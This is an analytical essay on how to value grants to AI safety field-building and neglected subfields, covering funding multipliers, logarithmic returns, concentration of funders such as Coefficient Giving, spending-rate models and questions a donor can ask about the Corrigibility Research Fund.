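If Kidd is even roughly right, the deduction is too small to matter. MATS would still look good if he were wrong by a factor of 100. But someone who accepts the same career data and thinks that one capabilities researcher does as much harm as 100 safety researchers do good should want MATS to close.

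One argument for a low h is that safety is the smaller field. Another commenter imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme adds 500 people to each field, capabilities grows by 5% and safety by 50%. The argument is persuasive if progress in each field depends on its proportional growth. It is less persuasive if the danger depends on how soon powerful AI arrives, because the extra 500 capabilities researchers would still bring that date closer.

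The argument for a high h usually starts from doubts about the safety work. A commenter on Bergal's post thinks most current alignment research is useless, as most work in any field is, and if a safety researcher achieves very little, many are needed to offset one person who does harm. Another commenter worries about research that makes today's AI systems behave well enough to sell but doesn't help to control much more capable ones. Such work would appear as safety work on a CV but may advance capabilities. If a third of the alumni Kidd counts in safety were doing it, the ratio would fall from 8 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1, and h would have to be below 1.5 for the programme to do more good than harm.

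Neither ratio accounts for what the alumni would have done without MATS. Some of those now in capabilities work were probably heading there anyway. The programme may also have drawn others away from it, since some scholars said they might otherwise have worked on something else at a technology company. An evaluator should count only the people the programme moved into or away from capabilities work.

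### When everyone follows the same funder

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the philanthropic funding expected for AI safety in 2026, and its staff advise dozens of other funders. If they misjudge which research matters, much of the field could make the same mistake. This risk comes partly from the trust that creates a multiplier. A grant attracts other donors when they trust the first funder's judgement, and the more they trust it, the more likely they are to choose the same kind of project.

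Suppose there are two approaches to a safety problem, A with a 30% chance of being sound and B with an independent 20% chance. Spending $50M on a sound approach gives an 80% chance of making it work, and spending $100M gives 95%. A large funder puts $50M into A, which yields a 24% chance of solving the problem. A second funder then adds another $50M. If it also chooses A, the chance rises to 28.5%. If it chooses B, the chance rises to about 36%. The funding multiplier is 1 in both cases, but the second $50M raises the chance of success by nearly three times as much when it goes to a different approach from the first.

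The evidence that this has happened in AI safety is mostly indirect. Kidd's 2023 list of criticisms includes bringing in too many newcomers who are naive or overly deferential, and people who defer to the same experts will tend to study the same things. One commenter on Bergal's post thinks that MATS concentrates on keeping the next generation of systems under control and does too little work on what a system far smarter than people should be asked to do. The commenter adds that this isn't obviously a mistake. MATS also says that it moved to a central review of applications in summer 2026, whereas each research stream had previously chosen its own fellows. This may be fairer to applicants, but it gives one set of reviewers more influence over who enters the field.

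Funders may also overlook original ideas. Abir-Am argues that the Rockefeller Foundation's molecular biology programme passed over some of the biologists with the most original plans. Neglected ideas would be even harder to identify in a field as young as AI safety.

A funder can narrow a field by the way it judges results, even if it has no strong opinions about research. Côté and Steuwer describe a farmer whose field is littered with rocks that take two people to lift. If she assumes that a second worker would achieve as little as she does alone, she never hires one. They argue that charity evaluators make this mistake when they assume that the next dollar will achieve about as much as the last. A research approach that needs $10M before it produces anything will look like a failure after $1M. If a dominant funder judges it at that point and stops funding it, the approach may have no other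 funder to turn to.

One good reply is that a large funder can back several approaches itself, as Coefficient does. It has given large sums to both Redwood and MATS, which Buck Shlegeris says represented two different philosophies of how to increase safety research. Coefficient also funds so much of the field that many of the less popular approaches would probably have no funding without it. Another good reply is that other funders can take up a subject that one funder declines, as Longview, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund did when Good Ventures decided not to fund research on AI welfare.

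That last case is less reassuring for more expensive subjects, because AI welfare needed only a few million dollars and three funders already knew about it. An approach that needed $50M a year would have far fewer other funders to turn to if Coefficient rejected it. Coefficient could reduce the risk by letting people who disagree with its staff allocate part of its money, as the FTX Future Fund did when it gave budgets to outsiders.

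## When does a multiplier justify the next dollar in a neglected subfield?

A large multiplier often adds little to the case for an early grant, because later money arrives when the subfield is bigger and each dollar usually achieves much less than the first ones did. The multiplier matters far more if the subfield needs a minimum size before it produces anything, if early work will show whether the idea is any good, or if only the total amount of work done by the time powerful AI arrives matters.

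### Logarithmic returns

Researchers in a new field tend to solve the easy problems first, so further progress takes more resources. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) turns this into a rule of thumb that benefits grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources a field has used, so each doubling of those resources adds about the same benefit.

Cotton-Barratt derives the rule from three assumptions about the problems in a field. Their difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and no single discovery is worth far more than the others. For example, a subfield might have five problems that cost $100,000 each to solve, five that cost $1M and five that cost $10M. The three groups cost $0.5M, $5M and $50M in total, but each brings roughly the same benefit.

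How researchers choose their problems doesn't seem to have much effect on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt compared taking the most valuable problems first, taking the easiest first, and working on everything at once, and found roughly logarithmic returns in all three. Marginal returns fell more slowly when researchers worked on everything at once. In one such case, doubling the resources used cut the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, instead of the 2 that logarithmic returns imply. He suspects that this is an artefact, because the researchers in his model run out of problems while real ones keep finding more.

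If the total benefit is k × ln(x), where x is the resources used, the next dollar is worth

k / x.

The constant k measures how much a field gains from a given percentage increase in resources. With the same k, a dollar achieves 25 times as much in a field that has $2M as in one that has $50M. (Strictly, x is all the money the field has ever used. But if a field grows at a steady percentage rate, its annual spending is a fixed fraction of that total, so annual figures give the same comparison.)

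The evidence for the rule is suggestive. Nicholas Rescher claimed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulate at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially, as one would expect from logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt adds that American drug approvals show the same pattern, though he accepts there may be other reasons. He also illustrates how to estimate k. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase adds 0.6 months, so doubling the spending would add about 14 months. Nobody has a comparable measure of output for AI safety, so a funder has to guess k.

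### Adding the multiplier

An early dollar may also bring in M later dollars from other donors. If the field has x0 now and x1 when the later dollars arrive, and each of those dollars would have done u of good elsewhere, the early dollar is worth

V = k/x0 + M × (k/x1 − u).

Take a subfield that spends $2M a year now and will spend $50M when the later money comes. M is 10, and the later donors would otherwise have given to something as good as a field spending $200M, so u is k/200. Measuring everything in millions of dollars,

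V = k/2 + 10 × (k/50 − k/200) = 0.5k + 0.15k = 0.65k.

A multiplier of 10 therefore raises the value of the grant by only 30%. It would raise the value almost elevenfold if the later dollars were as useful as the first. A multiplier of 3, the highest estimate from the Canadian charity studies, adds 9%. The multiplier would have to be about 33 to double the grant's value.

The table shows how much the multiplier adds, as a share of the first dollar's own value, if the later money arrives at other times.

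| Subfield's spending when later money arrives | M = 1 | M = 3 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5M | 39% | 117% | 390% |
| $10M | 19% | 57% | 190% |
| $50M | 3% | 9% | 30% |
| $200M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $500M | −0.6% | −1.8% | −6% |

A dollar given when the subfield is at $5M is worth more than ten given when it is at $50M. Above $200M, later donors would do more good elsewhere, so a higher multiplier makes the grant worse. A funder who hopes to attract later funding should therefore care much more about who might give next year than about the large foundations that might arrive in ten years.

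These figures depend on how steeply returns fall. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) argues that they fall less steeply than people often think. Cotton-Barratt also warns that returns at the very start of a field may be better than logarithmic. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's returns as falling more slowly, with the value of the next dollar proportional to 1/x^0.375, where x is the amount already spent.

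The next table repeats the example, with M at 10 and growth from $2M to $50M. On every curve, the later donors' other option is still a quarter as good as giving to the subfield.

| Returns | Value of a later dollar, compared with the first | Added by the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 4% | 30% |
| Square root | 20% | 150% |
| The curve for GiveWell | 30% | 220% |

A neglected subfield of AI safety is young by definition, so the square-root row may be the better guide. But Wagner-Döbler counted contributors, and Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of contributors is a good measure of progress.

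### If only the final total counts

The first term of the formula, k/x0, counts the full value of the easy problem an early research dollar solves, even though somebody else would probably have solved it later. Solving it sooner is still valuable if the subfield's results are useful every year, as new medicines are. But if all that matters is how much safety work people have done by the time powerful AI arrives, the next researcher just has a slightly harder problem to solve. The early dollar then adds one dollar to the final total and is worth k/x1, like any other.

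Two readers debated this under Toby Ord's article *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). One thought that people who work early do a larger fraction of the total work. The other replied that if early workers take the easiest tasks, they leave fewer of them for everyone else, so the two effects should cancel out.

With the numbers above, the grant's value falls to 0.02k + 0.15k = 0.17k, and the multiplier now accounts for nearly nine tenths of it. This can reverse a funder's choice between research and training. A research grant with no multiplier is worth 0.5k if early results are useful in themselves, and 0.02k if only the final total counts. A training grant that produces no research itself but has an M of 10 is worth 0.15k in both cases.

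Most safety research probably lies somewhere in between. Some of it helps with today's AI systems, and some early papers improve later ones by showing what to work on. But a funder who justifies an early research grant on the grounds that the subject is neglected should be able to say what the field gains from having the result soon.

### Subfields with a minimum size

The multiplier can also matter a lot if a subfield produces nothing until it reaches a certain size. For example, a subfield might need $10M a year, perhaps because its experiments require a full team and a lot of computing, but get only $2M. A $1M grant would achieve nothing by itself. With an M of 3 the subfield would get $6M, which still isn't enough. With an M of 7 it would reach $10M, so whether the subfield produces anything depends on the multiplier.

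Funders rarely know where the minimum is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between $2M and $20M, each extra $1M within that range raises the chance of reaching it by 5.6 percentage points. Later money is therefore as useful as the original grant. A $1M grant with an M of 10 brings in another $10M, so it raises the chance by 61 points.

But if the funder has no idea of the scale, returns become logarithmic again. Suppose the minimum could be anywhere from $2M to $200M, with each doubling equally likely. The first $1M above $2M then adds 8.8 points, and the next $10M adds only 3.2 points per million. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) studies the similar case of a single problem that might be easy or extremely hard. A minimum size therefore strengthens the case for a multiplier only if the funder knows roughly what it is.

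80,000 Hours thinks that increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problem areas. That seems plausible, because it's easy to name the smallest budget a particular laboratory could run on, but few people could say how much money a subfield needs.

If several funders agree on the minimum, they can make their grants conditional on each other's. Tallinn did something like this when Lightcone Commons launched. Manifund reports that he offered $10M for the first round on condition that other funders put in another $10M. This protects the first funder from paying for part of a project that needs full funding to work.

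### When neglect is a bad sign

A subfield may have little money because it is a poor idea. A donor should worry about this more if other funders have considered the idea and turned it down. Say a donor thinks there is an even chance that an idea is sound, and then learns that three experienced funders have rejected it. If such funders reject 60% of sound ideas and 90% of poor ones, and these three judged independently, the chance falls to 23%. If two of them simply followed the third, the three rejections count as one and the chance is 40%. If nobody had considered the idea, the chance would still be 50%.

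At 23%, the multiplier in the main example turns from a gain into a small loss. The first dollar is now worth about 0.11k. Each later dollar has an expected value of 0.0046k in the subfield and 0.005k elsewhere, so the early grant moves other donors' money to a slightly worse use.

That changes if the early work shows whether the idea is sound before the later donors decide. In effect, they then learn k. For example, a foundation might have $20M to spend. Each dollar would do three times as much good on a sound idea as it does elsewhere, and no good on a poor one. A $1M pilot study would show whether the idea is sound.

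| Foundation's belief that the idea is sound | Without the pilot | With the pilot, on average | M | Gain from the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Gives nothing | Gives $5M | 5 | Equal to $10M spent elsewhere |
| 60% | Gives $20M | Gives $12M | −8 | Equal to $8M spent elsewhere |

In the second row, the pilot lowers the foundation's expected giving by $8M, but it is still an excellent use of $1M because it stops the foundation from funding a poor idea. A donor who ranked grants by M would reject the pilot. Ranking by M would also reward researchers for optimistic findings, which bring in more money than honest negative ones.

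Real pilots seldom give such clear results. A small study can fail because the method needs more money, or succeed because the case was easy. But even an unreliable pilot may be more useful than a rough guess about whether the work will impress another foundation.

### Recruit early and research late?

Ord argued in 2014 that people who wanted to reduce existential risk should spend the next decade mostly on growth and steering, and leave more of the research on specific risks until later. His main reason, which he calls nearsightedness, is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that a different kind mattered, that regulation was the real problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

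Other kinds of work lose less value when done early. Finding out that a movement is heading in the wrong direction is more useful before it has trained hundreds of specialists. Skills and efficient organisations are useful for longer if people build them sooner, and new members can recruit others. Ord thought that an hour of early movement-building could well lead to a hundred hours of later work. He also found it plausible that research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while growth or steering could be worth ten times as much as later labour. He gave no data for these judgements.

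Ord did allow for some early research, because it can show whether a risk is real, give a subject academic credibility and attract people who would rather act than talk. One of his readers argued more strongly that a movement that only talks about doing research will attract people who like to talk about research. Ord was least certain about a further reason, that a research task may have many stages that must be done in order, so it has to start early to finish in time.

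He assumed there was plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040 overall and 2050 among leading AI researchers. Most of the risk then seemed 25 to 35 years away. If one hour grows to a hundred over 30 years, it grows by about 17% a year. At that rate, an hour becomes 1.6 hours in three years and 2.2 in five.

### A model of when to spend

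In 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a mathematical model of how fast funders should spend money on AI safety. They imagined one funder who controls the whole budget and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well. The funder has a stock of capital K and can spend it on research, at a rate s, or on influence over AI developers and governments, at a rate i. With Cook and Corlouer's own guesses for the main constants, the three stocks change as follows:

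dK/dt = r × K − s − i

dR/dt = s^0.3 − 0.03 × R

dI/dt = i^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25 × I.

Capital earns a return r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The research stock R grows with spending, but doubling spending raises new research by only 23%. About 3% of existing research goes out of date each year. Influence I fades much faster, by about a quarter a year, and c falls over time because more groups compete to influence the same companies. Research and influence together determine the chance of success on an S-shaped curve, where progress helps most in the middle and little at either end. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so it averages over a forecast of arrival dates.

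Cook and Corlouer found that funders should usually spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year in the 2020s, and estimated that actual spending was 3% or less. The highest rate was for a funder who thought safety was hard and expected AGI around 2030. Expected success was typically about 5–15% higher under the best schedule than under a default of spending only the yearly return, so a 20% chance of success would rise to 21–23%. Compared with spending a constant 4% of capital a year, the gain ranged from under 2% to 39%.

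The economist Philip Trammell thought the approach was broadly right for someone allocating the entire AI safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it must also consider how others will respond, which makes the problem a strategic game and much harder to solve. Cook replied that AI safety funders have similar enough goals to be treated as one funder. That may be a fair approximation while Coefficient Giving supplies most of the money. But a funding multiplier depends on how other donors respond, so a model with one funder can't capture that effect.

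Trammell also found mistakes that he thought made the numerical results unreliable. For example, Cook and Corlouer allowed for a "fire alarm", a last period in which everyone knows that AGI is coming, and gave spending in that period a smaller exponent. The comparison between early and late spending then depends on the unit of money. If the unit is $1M, spending $1M gives 1^0.3 = 1 before the alarm and 1^0.05 = 1 after it. If the unit is $1, the same spending gives 63 before and 2 after. Cook replied that the main results included no spending after the alarm, so this mistake didn't affect them, though he hadn't yet worked through all of Trammell's other points.

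The inputs are also out of date. Cook and Corlouer counted about $32 billion of wealth in effective altruism, but $17 billion of that was Bankman-Fried's fortune as *Forbes* estimated it in October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed.

A second version of the model is closer to the choice between field-building and direct work. The funder has a growing stock of things such as skills, people and trust, and can use it up on direct work that soon loses its value. The best plan was to use no more than about 3% of the stock a year at first if the median AGI date was 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it was 2030. This supports Ord, but largely because Cook and Corlouer assumed that the stock would grow by 40% a year, slowing towards 20%. In every case direct work peaked after the most likely date for AGI, which one reader found so odd that they wondered whether it refuted the model.

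### Less time for recruits

Coefficient Giving now thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and one commenter on Bergal's post expects AI to outperform top experts by 2028. If they are right, anyone who joins the field today has far less time to contribute than Ord imagined.

The friend argument shows how much this matters. A recruiter gives up a year of direct work, and the people she brings in then need some time to become useful. To break even, she must add this many people who are as able as she is and who wouldn't otherwise have joined:

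1 / (years until powerful AI − 1 − years to become useful).

| Years until powerful AI | Six months to become useful | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1 | Impossible |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Training time hardly matters if powerful AI is 20 years away, but it can determine whether recruitment is worthwhile if powerful AI is three years away. If many recruits do useful work within a year, as Bergal says, a recruiter who adds two people a year passes easily even on the three-year timeline. She relies on cases she has seen as a grantmaker, which probably overrepresent people who did well. Her claim also seems more likely to hold for policy and communications than for technical research, where AI systems may soon do much of what a beginner can do.

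When powerful AI is expected soon, slower kinds of growth lose more of their value. A new professorship, a doctoral programme or a student group for first-years may not produce results in time, and donations that would begin in year eight are worth nothing if powerful AI comes in year five. But funders can weigh several possible dates. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of powerful AI within five years and a 50% chance of it taking twenty or more can still count half of a doctoral programme's long-run value, which may be a lot.

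### Money on the way

Money may be scarcer now than it will be once large new donors arrive. In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman wrote in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that he was thinking of giving more than his usual half of his income and drawing on his savings. He reasoned that many of Anthropic's staff share his outlook and could have billions of dollars to give after the company goes public. At the time, the median date for this on a prediction market was June 2027. If he is right, x1 in the formula will be high whatever anyone does now, and a dollar that a grant attracts in 2028 will be worth little.

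The sums are very uncertain. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, which Transformer valued at about $37.8 billion, but they may not fulfil their pledges, and most of the money may go to other causes. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake that an Anthropic employee valued at about $220 billion earlier in 2026. If the Foundation gave 1% of such a stake to AI safety each year, that would exceed everything philanthropists expect to give the field in 2026. The Foundation has given more slowly so far. Manifund, citing Inside Philanthropy, reports that by late September it had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

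As funding grows, people and organisations that can use it well also become scarcer relative to the money available. This gives field-building a value that M doesn't measure. Suppose funders will offer AI safety $5 billion in 2028 whatever happens, but the field can use only $3 billion of it well, and the rest goes to projects a tenth as good. A $20M programme today that creates organisations able to use another $200M well would add as much good as $180M of well-spent money. Its M would be zero because funders would have offered the $5 billion anyway.

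Grantmakers are in short supply too. Coefficient's staff say in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they extended a hiring deadline to 24 May 2026 because too few people had applied. Coefficient had no open roles by mid-October, so it may have filled the posts. Manifund's estimates add up to about 140 full-time staff, excluding part-time evaluators, for the $1.85 billion that the thirteen main funders expect to give in 2026, or about $13M per staff member. The OpenAI Foundation had named only three people in its AI resilience team, or $83M per person, and outsiders could not apply to it to fund safety work.

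Prizes are one way to spend more without hiring many more grantmakers. An entrant in an essay competition on how to handle the new money pointed to the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10M for a private spaceflight and led 26 teams to spend over $100M. That tenfold return is gross, since some of the teams might have built spacecraft anyway. Judges can tell whether a spacecraft has reached space, but the rules for a prize for making an AI system safe would be much harder to write.

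Funders who expect the new money are already trying to enlarge the field. In September 2026 Coefficient opened Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organisations, with grants from $200,000 to more than $200M. BlueDot plans to grow from 20 staff to about 50 within a year. This is sensible if the new donors come and give to AI safety. Otherwise, the field will have many new organisations that depend on the same few funders for a much larger payroll.

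### Questions for a donor

The Corrigibility Research Fund is a useful example for testing claims about multipliers. Corrigibility researchers look for ways to build AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. In its first round, the fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, according to Manifund. A donor who hopes that another $100,000 would help turn corrigibility into a large subfield should first try to answer these questions.

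1. **How much is the subfield really spending?** Researchers at universities and AI companies may do similar work under another name. If the true figure is $5M a year and not $500,000, the first dollar is worth a tenth as much.
2. **Why is it small?** It's worth asking funders who have turned such work down, and checking whether they made up their own minds.
3. **Who would give next, and what would they give up?** The fund is moving to Lightcone Commons for its second round. If the donors there already planned to support AI safety, a larger sum for corrigibility may just mean less for something else.
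4. **When would they give?** Another $200,000 next year could easily be worth more than $2M after the Anthropic donors arrive, and either could come too late if powerful AI is close.
5. **What would the money pay for?** Rejecting more than 90 applicants could mean that the fund was short of money, or that it was short of good applicants. In the second case, the donor should look for mentors and training before larger grants.
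6. **What result would make other funders stay away?** If no result could, the early work won't teach them much about k.
7. **Is the grant worth making if nobody follows?** In the main example above, more than three quarters of the value was there without any multiplier. If a donor would refuse the grant at an M of zero, the whole case depends on the number they know least about.
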